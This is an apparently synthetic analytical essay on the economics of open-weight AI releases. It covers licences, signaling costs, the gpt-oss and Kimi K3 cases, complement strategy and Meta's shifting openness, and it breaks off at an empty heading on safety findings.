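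The four no-cost versions all describe the same situation, in which X bears no cost whatever it does, yet their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. This 1.34-point gap, which comes from wording alone, is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments. Comparisons within a row of the table are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between rows. Reducible costs appear to have an unusually large effect mainly because their no-cost score is the lowest. Their high-cost score is almost the same as the one for tied hands.

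People also do not always act on a threat they rate as credible. In an earlier study, Quek had people play a signaling game for real stakes and found that receivers backed down equally often with or without a sunk-cost signal. All of these experiments were about threats, while a developer that publishes weights is usually trying to reassure people.

The weak result for installment costs is probably the most relevant to weight releases, because a developer loses sales over time. Quek suggests that people discount future costs and doubt that the sender will pay them in full. A developer that gives up a year of revenue may therefore get less credit than if it had publicly given up the same sum on the day of release. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that has applied the four mechanisms to AI, adds that companies may think about these costs differently from governments.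 A ministry could easily interpret a release as a sacrifice when the company considers it a marketing expense.

### What makes a release cheap

A developer loses fewer sales by releasing a model that is behind the frontier, but c depends more on how much better the model is than what customers could already get for free. If a rival has published an equally good model, most of the customers who wanted to leave have already left, so c might be 2 instead of the 12 it would have been before.

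The cost of a release, c, can still be high for a model a few months behind the best closed one, because many customers don't need the best. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that closed models' lead mattered mainly for tasks that would take a person eight to twelve hours. For shorter tasks, an open model was also good enough. A company that earns most of its money from routine work could therefore lose a lot of business by releasing the weights of a model that no longer tops any ranking.

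A release also costs a developer little when its income comes from elsewhere. 李 (2026) gives several examples in *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* ("Why are open weights the engine of AI innovation?"). Meta earns its money from advertising, which an open model doesn't threaten. Alibaba's Qwen models bring customers to its cloud service, and cheaper models increase demand for Nvidia's chips. For Nvidia, c may well be below zero. In the example, every type of developer releases when c is 3 or less, so a release from such a company leaves observers' estimate at 0.3, however good the model is.

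Developers without another business may still lose little by releasing weights if customers prefer to buy from them. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, and analysts quoted by Outlook Business expect computing costs to keep most users from running the model themselves. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure and computing costs, the most common difficulty.

Moonshot's history suggests that releasing weights can even earn back what it costs. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to release the weights of later ones, according to the blog Interconnected. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that the company's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million about a month after it released K2.5, and that some business customers offered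 tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments and prepaid guarantees for priority on its servers. Fortune later put the revenue figure above $200 million. Some of this growth would presumably have come without open weights, since K2.5 was also better than its predecessors.

Limited computing power lowers c further. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups after it launched K3. A company whose servers are full loses nothing when a customer it could not have served goes to another host. If it later buys more servers, it does lose a sale when that customer goes elsewhere, so c can rise after the release.

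### Licences as a measure of cost

A customer who can't run a large model at home still doesn't have to buy from its developer, because other hosts may offer it for less. The licence determines whether those hosts owe the developer anything. Since outsiders can't see the developer's lost sales, the licence, which they can read, is one of the better clues to c.

| Model | Licence | Main commercial condition |
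|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | MIT | None beyond keeping the licence notice |
| GLM-5.2 | MIT | None beyond keeping the licence notice |
| Llama models | Meta's own | Services with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Very large products must display the name "Kimi K2" |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Model-hosting firms with over $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement |

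The MIT software licence lets anyone use, change and sell what it covers. DeepSeek (2026) distributes V4's weights and code under this licence while also selling access through an API, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page lists the same licence for the August version. *GLM 5.2 FP8*, the download page for one version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, advertises "no regional limits". Zhipu also sells GLM-5.2 through an API and through coding plans at $12.60 to $112 a month, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. But any cloud company can sell the same models at a lower price without paying DeepSeek or Zhipu.

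Moonshot closed off much of that route with K3. Its licence applies to companies that give others access to a model in a way that lets them control the inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve months, including revenue unrelated to Kimi, it must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform exceeds it. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt, as are apps that only build it into a feature, although the largest products must display the model's name.

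Moonshot has tried to earn money from this clause. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their K3 revenue, though the companies had not reached an agreement. When the weights came out on July 27, seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that most charged the same price as Moonshot, so customers had little to gain on price by switching to them.

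Suppose, in the worked example, that publishing a model under MIT terms costs its developer 12, of which 10 is lost sales. If a K3-style licence recovers 4 of those 10, the cost of release, c, falls to 8. Some model sellers would then find a release worthwhile, so observers who would have raised their probability that the developer is public-minded to 1 should raise it only to 0.8.

In July 2025 Moonshot asked large users of K2 only to display the model's name. A year later, with a model much closer to the frontier, it wanted a share of the money. A model seller would do roughly this as free release became more expensive, but so might a public-minded developer with no other income, since it has to pay for its next model. 李 reports that MiniMax set a similar threshold for its M3 model, and compares both companies with database makers such as MongoDB, which changed their licences when cloud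 companies profited from their free software.

The new terms protect Moonshot's sales but also make them easier for the US government to block. Interconnected points out that an American host could previously download a Kimi model without dealing with the company, and that courts might not let the government forbid this. A contract with Moonshot is a business transaction with a Chinese company, which existing sanctions and national-security rules cover more clearly.

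An MIT licence doesn't guarantee that a release was expensive. 李 describes it as DeepSeek's way of attracting developers and building a brand, and a company that already sells very cheaply may have little profit to lose to other hosts. The licence shows that the developer gave up one way of recovering its costs, but not how large those costs were.

### The case of gpt-oss

OpenAI earns its money by selling access to models, so it might lose a lot of revenue by publishing one. On August 5, 2025, it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It used the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the models without paying OpenAI.

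Altman presented the release as a gift. *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019* (Jackson, 2025) reported that he called the model "the result of billions of dollars of research" and said OpenAI wanted to get AI to as many people as possible. In a statement reprinted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches two open AI reasoning models*, he tied the release to the company's mission and described AI "available for free to all and for wide benefit".

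The billions, like any training bill, are not part of c, and the rest is cheap talk.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) states that open models "complement our hosted models" and that the paid API is "the best option" for customers who want images, built-in tools and close integration. A company that wanted to look selfless would have no reason to say this, so it is easier to believe than the announcement's claims of wide benefit.

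Releasing gpt-oss put some of OpenAI's sales at risk. OpenAI reported that the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of its paid models, on standard reasoning tests, and could run on a single high-end chip. VentureBeat expected the release to reduce use of OpenAI's paid models, "perhaps a lot". Four months earlier, Fortune (2025) had judged that OpenAI could not release an open model that competed with its paid ones. gpt-oss also added to what the public already had. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Jackson lists it at 19% with tools, against 8.5% for DeepSeek R1, whose score covers only the text questions.

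Even so, gpt-oss put only a small part of OpenAI's business at risk. VentureBeat put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at $13 billion, of which about $2.9 billion came from the API. People who pay for ChatGPT were unlikely to start running their own models. If gpt-oss had taken away a tenth of the API business, OpenAI would have lost $290 million a year, or about 2% of its revenue, and would have saved the cost of serving those customers. OpenAI told reporters that most API customers already used other developers' open models alongside its own, so it was already losing some of that business. On August 7, two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, so customers who wanted its best model still had to pay. AIwire's *GPT-5 Arrives As OpenAI Explores $500B Valuation and Ships Open Models* (2025) placed both launches in the same week as talks about a share sale that would value the company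 at $500 billion.

Blame for misuse is harder to estimate. OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become by training it on biology and hacking data, as an attacker might, until it no longer refused requests. The company reported that even this version stayed below the "high" danger level in its own safety framework, and three outside expert groups reviewed the method. It also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems. The tests and prizes cost little for a company of that size, and they presumably reduced the blame it expected to face later. They are better evidence of how OpenAI handles risk than of how much it values access.

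OpenAI also stood to gain from the release. It might win back developers who had moved to Chinese models and please the Trump administration, which had endorsed open-weight models the month before. OpenAI publicly described the release as fitting American policy priorities.

Altogether, c was probably low, perhaps 3 or less, which would leave observers' probability at 0.3. Taking VentureBeat's warning about lost usage more seriously might put c at 5, which would raise the probability to 0.5. But the 0.5 assumes that being thought public-minded was worth 10 to OpenAI, which may have had more at stake than most developers. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was suing it, and he and other critics accused it of betraying its founding principles. Altman had said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. If the stake was 20, a seller would gain 6 from looking like an average developer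 and lose 5 by releasing, so all sellers would release and the probability would stay at 0.3.

In the six years before gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published old models at little commercial cost and did not. This is some evidence that it was acting as a seller, because in the example a developer that stays closed when release costs little looks like one. But an obsolete model is also of little use to the public, so a public-minded developer might not have bothered either. Publishing o3, the paid model that scored 24.9% on the same exam, would have been more revealing in August 2025. OpenAI kept it closed, as a seller would, but a public-minded developer would have done the same if giving away a model that good cost it more than 15.

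## Release as a move against competitors

So far the cost of release, c, has been a loss that a developer accepts for its reputation or principles. But a release also changes what other companies can sell and how much they can charge, and some developers gain more from those changes than they lose in sales. Such a developer would publish its weights even if doing so didn't improve its reputation with customers, recruits or regulators.

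### Making a complement cheap

Two products are complements when people tend to buy them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. In Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, used this idea to argue that most large companies paying programmers to write free software did so because they sold something that went with it. IBM, for example, was becoming a consulting company, and businesses that spend less on software can spend more on consultants.

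Suppose a customer will pay up to $10 for a job that needs both an AI model and rented computing power. If the model's owner charges $7, a cloud company can charge at most $3 for the computing. If an equally good model is free, the cloud company can charge up to $10, or it can charge less and win customers who would pay less than $7 for the job.

The cloud company keeps this gain only if it faces little competition itself. If a dozen cloud companies run the same free model, they will undercut each other and customers will get most of the saving. Gwern, in *Laws of Tech*, describes the general strategy as trying to dominate one layer of a product while encouraging fierce competition in the others. It went wrong for IBM, which published the technical details of its PC so that other firms would make cheap add-ons. Microsoft then licensed its operating system to IBM's competitors as well as to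 IBM, PCs themselves became cheap, and much of the profit moved to Microsoft.

Nvidia is unusually well placed to benefit from free models, which all need chips. Artzi (2026) adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia would rather sell to many buyers that are each too weak to develop their own chips. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind.

A chip maker gains from a free model no matter who trained it, so each company in this position would be happy to let another pay for the training. A company has more reason to publish its own model if nobody else offers one as good, or if the model works especially well with the company's other products.

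### Pulling down rivals' prices

A developer can also use a release to hurt a competitor that depends on selling models. Hosts that offer the same open model compete mainly on price and speed. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that customers on OpenRouter paid about 84% less for open models than for closed ones.

A closed developer doesn't have to match that price for everyone. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics writes that customers with little to gain from a better model switch to the cheap one, while those with the most to gain stay. The closed developer's best response is therefore to cut prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between suppliers.

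Some price data fit this account. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cheapest models at each level of performance on a test of hard science questions. Prices dropped suddenly for closed models that scored between 40% and 60%, but not for open models with similar scores. Cheaper technology would probably have lowered prices for both, so competition is a plausible cause.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) claims that competition began to drive prices down faster in May 2024. DeepSeek V2 launched that month at $0.14 per million input tokens. But OpenAI launched GPT-4o in the same month, at $5 for performance that had cost $30, so the timing cannot show how much of the change was due to DeepSeek. Du also chose the date by testing many and keeping the one with the strongest result, so the reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the strength of the evidence.

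The effect was brief at the top of the market. DeepSeek R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens in early 2025, when OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $15. By the next quarter, Du's figure for reasoning models was back to $10. Nagle and Yue found that closed models still handled about 80% of the text in their OpenRouter data and took more than 95% of the revenue, even though open models usually caught up within three to six months. They suggest switching costs, trust in familiar brands and distrust of foreign models as possible reasons. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also found only a weak link between a model's price and its use.

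Customers have since become more willing to switch, judging by Mozilla's August 2026 count of OpenRouter's busiest models, though OpenRouter is a small and price-conscious part of the market. Developers can still protect some of their income by selling more than the model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places the competitive pressure mainly on models rather than on the services sold around them.

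### Becoming the standard, and catching up

A popular free product can become the one that everyone else designs for. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC worried that Sun Microsystems would control the graphics software used on Unix workstations. According to the programmer Eric Raymond, whom Gwern quotes, DEC funded a free alternative, the X Window System, and recruited smaller companies to support it. Sun lost its advantage in graphics, and competition moved towards hardware, where DEC was strong.

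*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) finds similar reasoning in AI and calls it strategic market openness. Mark Zuckerberg has said that open-source software "often becomes an industry standard", which makes it easier for Meta to bring outside improvements into its own products. Google's TensorFlow, a free toolkit for building AI systems, worked smoothly with the specialized chips that Google rents out through its cloud. Governments may also value a standard. Fortune reported that when OpenAI released gpt-oss, Sam Altman said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States".

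The owner of a standard may want to tighten its terms later. Gwern's examples include Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, which opened the game's core rules to other publishers in 2000 to draw them onto its system and sell more rulebooks. In 2022, after the game had boomed, the company introduced a more restrictive licence. It backed down when other publishers announced their own licence and said they would defend the old one in court. A model developer can likewise tighten the terms for its next version.

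For a developer that is behind, getting people to use the model at all may matter more than setting a standard. Few customers have a reason to try a closed model that is slightly worse than its competitors. Openness gives them a reason, and some of them will improve the model, write tools for it and report its faults. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that chooses how open to be before another company adapts its model. Being more open reduces what the developer earns from its share of their joint revenue and makes it rely more on gains in reputation, but it also lets the other company adapt the model more cheaply. As the original model gets better, the developer generally prefers to close it, even when openness would bring a fairly large gain in reputation.

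Foster's list of major releases up to August 2025 fits this pattern. Google and OpenAI published lightweight models and xAI published an old one, while Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek published their leading models. The developer in Qiu and colleagues' model doesn't value access for its own sake, so being behind is enough to explain openness. However, Qiu and colleagues treat the gain in reputation as a fixed number, whereas in the worked example it depends on what observers conclude from the release.

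A release may also help a developer hire. Artzi notes that people who contribute to open-source projects gain experience and something to put on a résumé. A researcher whose work appears in a published model can show it to any future employer, and might accept a lower salary in return. This benefit doesn't depend on the company's motives, so it reduces c. The appeal of working for a company with good values is separate, and is part of the 10 that reputation is worth in the example. There is little direct evidence of how much either matters.

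### Assuring customers that they can leave

A business that adopts a model has to connect it to its data, write instructions for it and test the results. After the business has paid for this work, the developer can raise its prices. Customers who expect that may never adopt the model. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) showed that a monopolist in this position can earn more by committing to let competitors in later. One way to do this is second sourcing, which means licensing another company to supply the same product.

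Suppose a product is worth $10 a year to a customer for two years, costs nothing to make and costs the customer $12 to set up. In the second year the seller will charge the full $10, because the customer has already spent the $12. The customer foresees this, so it would adopt the product only if the seller paid the customer $2 in the first year. If the seller can't do that, there is no sale, even though the product is worth $8 more over the two years than it costs to set up.

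If the seller licenses a competitor, competition will hold the second-year price down to $3, so the customer can afford to pay $5 in the first year. Even if half the customers then move to the competitor, the seller earns an average of $6.50 per customer instead of nothing. If the setup cost were only $4, the seller could charge $6 in the first year and $10 in the second, keeping the entire gain without licensing a competitor.

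Publishing weights works in much the same way. Customers can move the model they already use to another host, or run it themselves, without adapting a new one. The developer cannot cancel this arrangement, which makes it firmer than many licensing contracts. Its terms still matter, though, because large hosts have less room to undercut Moonshot's price if they have to give it a share of their Kimi K3 revenue.

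This is a commitment in the strict sense and can be valuable, but customers can learn little from it about the developer's values. A model seller would make it whenever the extra adoption was worth more than the lost power to raise prices.

### Why a profit-seeking developer may open, close and open again

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) studies how a developer's openness should change as its customers become more dependent on it. Openness here means everything that makes a model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights. The analysis involves an established developer, a newcomer with a competing model, and an app company that adapts one of the two developers' models for its users.

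In the first period, only the established developer has a model to offer. It decides whether to charge a high or low fee per unit of use and how open to be. The app company then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. A low fee and greater openness both make that effort more worthwhile, and a better app attracts more use.

The newcomer arrives in the second period and charges the low fee. The app company can then stay or switch. It learned how to work with the established model in the first period, which makes staying easier. But the tools and information that the established developer made public also help with the newcomer's model, which makes switching easier. The app company stays when kQ is at least η, where Q is its first-period effort, k is the strength of the learning effect, and η is the established developer's openness.

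The established developer has three strategies worth considering.

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, be fully open and let the app company leave. With no future sales to protect, the developer has no reason to hold anything back.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee but restrict openness just enough to keep the app company.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, so that the app company uses the model more and learns more about it. The developer can then be more open without losing the customer.

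In one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, the high fee is 2.5, the low fee is 0.5 and the maximum openness is 1.5. Their formulas give these profits for the established developer.

| Strength of learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Best choice | Openness chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | Harvest | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | Defend | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | Dominate | 1.29 |

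When k is small, keeping the customer would mean giving up too much current revenue. When k reaches about 0.19, future sales become worth protecting and openness drops sharply, from 1.5 to about 0.32. It then rises slowly until k is about 0.24, when the developer switches to the low fee and openness jumps to about 1.14. The developer wants only profit throughout, so an observer who took openness as a measure of principle would wrongly conclude that it had abandoned its values and later recovered them.

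For the same reason, a government requirement to be open can backfire. At k = 0.25, a developer forced to be fully open could not keep the app company, so the developer would go back to Harvest and raise its fee. The app company's first-period effort would then fall from 5.1 to 3.1. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the loss outweighs the second-period benefit of a newcomer's model that is easier to adapt.

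Xu and colleagues' economic model fits some weight releases better than others. They assume that the established developer controls the price of using its AI model, but under an MIT licence other hosts could undercut the high fee that Harvest relies on. A licence like Kimi K3's is closer to what they describe. They also assume that the two AI models are about equally capable, although customers often switch to get a more capable one. If what the app company learns carries over to the newcomer's model, the established developer finds it harder to keep the company as a customer. Xu and colleagues warn that prices, openness and customer loyalty can't by themselves show which strategy a company is following.

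### Adding a platform company to the worked example

The earlier example had only public-minded developers and model sellers. We now add platform companies, which gain when models become cheap. We assume for the moment that they don't value wide access for its own sake. Observers initially think a developer has a 0.2 probability of being public-minded, 0.3 of being a platform company and 0.5 of being a model seller.

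As before, being thought public-minded is worth up to 10 to any developer, and a public-minded developer gets an extra 5 from wide access. A platform company gets an extra 25 from cheaper models, which is counted separately from c so that c stays the same for everyone. At the costs considered here, a platform company gains from releasing its weights, whatever observers believe.

If releasing weights costs 8, public-minded developers and platform companies release and sellers don't. Of every 50 releases, 20 come from public-minded developers and 30 from platform companies, so a release raises the probability that a developer is public-minded only from 0.2 to 0.4. A probability of 0.4 is worth 4 to the developer. A public-minded developer gets 4 + 5 − 8 = 1 from releasing and 0 from staying closed, so it releases. A seller would get 4 − 8 = −4 from releasing, so it stays closed.

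At a cost of 12, the public-minded developer would get 4 + 5 − 12 = −3 from releasing, so it stays closed too. Only platform companies release. The probability that a developer is public-minded therefore falls to 0 after a release, whereas it rose to 1 at this cost when there were only two types. If a developer stays closed, the probability rises to about 0.29.

| Cost of release (c) | Public-minded developers | Platform companies | Model sellers | Probability of "public-minded" after a release |
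|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Release | Release | Release | 0.2 |
| Between 2 and 4 | Release | Release | Release some of the time | c/10 |
| 4 to 9 | Release | Release | Stay closed | 0.4 |
| Above 9, up to about 22 | Stay closed | Release | Stay closed | 0 |

Observers' expectations can make matters worse for public-minded developers. When releasing costs 8, there is also an equilibrium in which observers assume that every release comes from a platform company. A public-minded developer would then get no credit for releasing and would lose 3, so it stays closed, which makes the assumption correct.

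Outsiders can avoid much of this confusion if they know how a developer earns its money. If they can rule out a platform company, only two types remain, and a release at a cost of 12 is again conclusive evidence that the developer is public-minded. A public-minded developer with no other business therefore has a good reason to publish its accounts along with its weights. Many real companies are harder to classify. Google, for example, sells closed models, rents out computing and designs chips.

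### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, arguing that these models widen access, strengthen competition and improve safety. They also wrote that customers want to know they won't become "locked into a single provider". This is Farrell and Gallini's argument from the buyer's side.

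OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories of the open-weights letter. According to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, Altman said at the time that he was "glad to see" the support for open models. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) reported that OpenAI then signed while Google was still absent. Google joined the same weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2 and credited Microsoft with organising the letter. Microsoft's later copy also lists Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

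| Main product | Examples of signatories | What they could gain from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | More models to run, and more buyers too small to design chips |
| Rented computing | Microsoft, Amazon | More customers who need servers |
| Software built on AI models | Replit, Box | Lower costs and more control over the model |
| Open models, or a platform for sharing them | Mistral, Hugging Face | Freedom to keep publishing, and more users |
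| Closed models | OpenAI | Less government control over releases, perhaps |

Most of this is predictable from the companies' business models. Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that the president of Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, said openly that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), how a company makes money can help predict its position. Artzi, who supports open models, applies the same reasoning to academics, whose research depends on open models.

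OpenAI's signature is harder to explain this way, because a ban on Chinese models would have removed some of its cheapest competitors and signing seems to go against its own interest. But OpenAI gave up very little by signing. Its signature was one of more than 200 and probably had little effect on whether a ban happened, and the letter didn't commit any company to publishing anything. Forlini also suggests a possible benefit. In June the government had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it launched GPT-5.6 Sol. A company in that position has reason to oppose government control over which models people may use, whatever it thinks of open weights.

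The timing weakens the evidence further. By the time OpenAI signed, Microsoft and Nvidia were already on the list, and a company's absence from it was becoming news. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) later described Anthropic as alone in defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also depended on. As in the pooling equilibrium, a company might sign mainly because observers would draw conclusions if it didn't.

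Three days after the letter came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that they strengthen competition and give customers more control, but disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He also denied that he wanted to protect Anthropic's business, but a company with that motive would have denied it too. Still, the need to sell closed models can't be the whole reason Anthropic refused to sign, because OpenAI had the same need and signed.

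### A profitable act can still be sincere

Forlini, who was sceptical of everyone in the debate, thought some of the concern was probably genuine. A company's leaders can believe open models are good for the world and also know that the company will profit from them. They may even have chosen the business partly because they thought it would both do good and make money.

Companies also don't always act on the strategy that would explain their behaviour. Spolsky first described Netscape's decision to open-source its web browser as a way to make browsers cheap, but then admitted that its managers more likely didn't know what they were doing and went along with a plan from their programmers that happened to suit the company. He thought Sun, a hardware company, acted against its own interest when it promoted Java, which let the same software run on anyone's hardware. He attributed this to anger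 at Microsoft.

The worked example left out sincere platform companies. Suppose a third of platform companies value wide access for its own sake, and all platform companies release because it is profitable. After a release, the probability that a given platform company is sincere is still a third, because the sincere and insincere companies all profit from releasing and all do it. A critic who concludes from the profit that the company is insincere makes the same mistake as an admirer who takes the release as proof of good intentions.

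Observers could instead look for parts of a release that the profitable strategy doesn't require, but these are hard to identify. For example, Nvidia publishes training data for its Nemotron models, though people don't need it to run them. But anyone who uses that data to train a new model will need chips, which Nvidia sells.

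## Telling goals from strategy: Meta's record from 2023 to 2026

Platform companies publish model weights when doing so helps their business, whether or not they sincerely care about access, so outsiders can't infer a company's motives from a single release. A series of decisions provides more evidence, because circumstances change between decisions and a company that cares about access has reason to respond differently from one that doesn't. Meta is a useful case because it published its leading models for two years, kept the next one closed, then published a version of it, and Mark Zuckerberg publicly explained the policy at most of these steps.

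### Four tests

If a self-interested developer in the same position would also have released the model, the release shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the actual developer's goals. An observer judging whether it would have needs to know what the actual developer was selling at the time, how good the free alternatives were, and what that developer gained from cheaper models.

*Did openness last when the incentives changed?* Suppose 300 platform companies publish their models while it is profitable, and 100 of them also value wide access for its own sake. Publishing then becomes costly. Of the 100 sincere companies, 60 keep publishing and 40 stop. Of the other 200, 20 keep publishing, perhaps by misjudgement, and 180 stop. A company that keeps publishing now has a 75% chance of being sincere (60 of 80), up from 33%. The chance for a company that stops falls to 18% (40 of 220). These invented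 numbers illustrate why stopping is evidence against sincerity but doesn't prove insincerity.

A developer might withhold something to protect its profits, because competitors would pay for it or use it against the developer, or to prevent harm, because it is dangerous. Both reasons usually apply to its best model, so keeping that model closed fits either motive. Licence clauses are often easier to interpret. A clause that bars only large competitors from using a model does little for safety, which suggests a commercial motive.

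*Did the stated reasons predict later conduct?* A reason is cheap talk when a developer first gives it, but it usually implies a prediction about what the developer will do later. A developer that publishes because it doesn't sell models should publish less when it starts selling them. A developer that withholds a model because the model is dangerous should also withhold a more dangerous successor. If a reason would fit any later conduct, the fact that it fits what happened is not evidence that the developer meant it.

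### The Llama years

Meta's terms changed several times.

| Date | Model | Weights and licence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers only, for non-commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Public, with free commercial use for services below 700 million monthly users; no use of outputs to improve other language models |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Same user limit, but developers may use outputs to improve other models |
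| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Same user limit |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No weights |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Public, under Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | No weights |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Public, under a new Meta licence with "limited commercial terms" |

About a week after Meta began sharing the first LLaMA with researchers, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta didn't choose this, so the leak isn't evidence of its goals. But hobbyists and academics quickly adapted the model and wrote software to run it on ordinary computers, so Meta could see how much outside work a public release would attract before it decided what to do with Llama 2.

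Llama 2 was free for nearly all businesses. The exception, for services with more than 700 million monthly users, affected only a handful of companies, mostly Meta's biggest competitors. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*, the Open Source Initiative objected that same month that Llama 2 was not open source, because Meta restricted how people could use it. The user limit has no obvious safety purpose, because attackers don't run services that large. The rule against using Llama's outputs to improve other models also protected Meta's position, until Meta dropped it with Llama 3.1.

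Meta would very probably have published these models out of self-interest alone. It earned its money from advertising, trailed OpenAI, and stood to gain from a cheap complement to its own products. Zuckerberg said much of this in a public letter in July 2024. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to*, quotes him as writing that "Releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for a company that sells access to closed models. He also said he didn't want Meta to depend on another company's closed platform for AI, as its apps already depend on Apple's rules on iPhones.

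These reasons are easy to believe because they make Meta look less generous. But the letter also included a public-minded argument, that open models keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. If Meta published because it had no model sales to lose, we would expect it to become more closed once it had some, but if it published mainly to prevent concentration, we would expect it to keep publishing and to try hardest when a few closed companies are ahead.

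Zuckerberg had also left himself an exception. He said on a podcast in 2024 that it might not be safe to publish a model after a large change in capabilities. In July 2025 he wrote in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". The earlier remark shows that Meta didn't invent the safety exception when it later wanted to close a model. A sceptic could still point to the timing of the essay. Llama 4 had disappointed people three months before, and Zuckerberg was spending heavily on a new team and preparing the public for the possibility that its work would stay closed.

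### Why Meta closed Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark, the new team's first model, on April 8, 2026. People could use it free in the Meta AI app, but nobody outside Meta got the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised new open-source models later in the Muse family. Alexandr Wang, who leads the team, said the same, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

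Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), published while the market was still open, reported that Meta's shares had risen 6% that day. Investors learned several things at once, including that an expensive new team had produced something competitive, so the rise doesn't measure how much they valued closing the model. It also includes the effect of whatever moved the rest of the market. To isolate the effect of closing the model, one would need to know how the shares would have moved if Meta had launched an equally good model with public weights. At most, the rise shows that closing the model didn't alarm investors enough to outweigh the good news.

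#### Revenue

Unlike in 2024, Meta now had a model it wanted to sell. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* describes a shift towards models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for. The Decoder says Meta's enormous spending eventually had to start paying for itself.

The sales themselves can't have been worth much to Meta. Enterprise DNA's directory page *Muse Spark 1.2* lists a later version at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, slightly below the July list price of GLM-5.2, whose weights are free. Advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. That rate comes to about $237 billion a year, and an API business with annual sales of $2 billion would add less than 1% to it.

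Future sales are a better explanation. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the summer, more than a quarter of what Meta earns from advertising. A company hoping for a share of that market might keep its first competitive model closed even if it expected few early sales.

Meta also gets training data from some customers who use its servers. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* lists a version of the model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, a discount of more than 90%, for customers who let Meta train on their inputs and outputs. Meta evidently values this data highly. A customer who runs downloaded weights elsewhere sends Meta neither fees nor data, so Meta may have given up more by releasing weights than its API sales suggest.

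#### Safety findings

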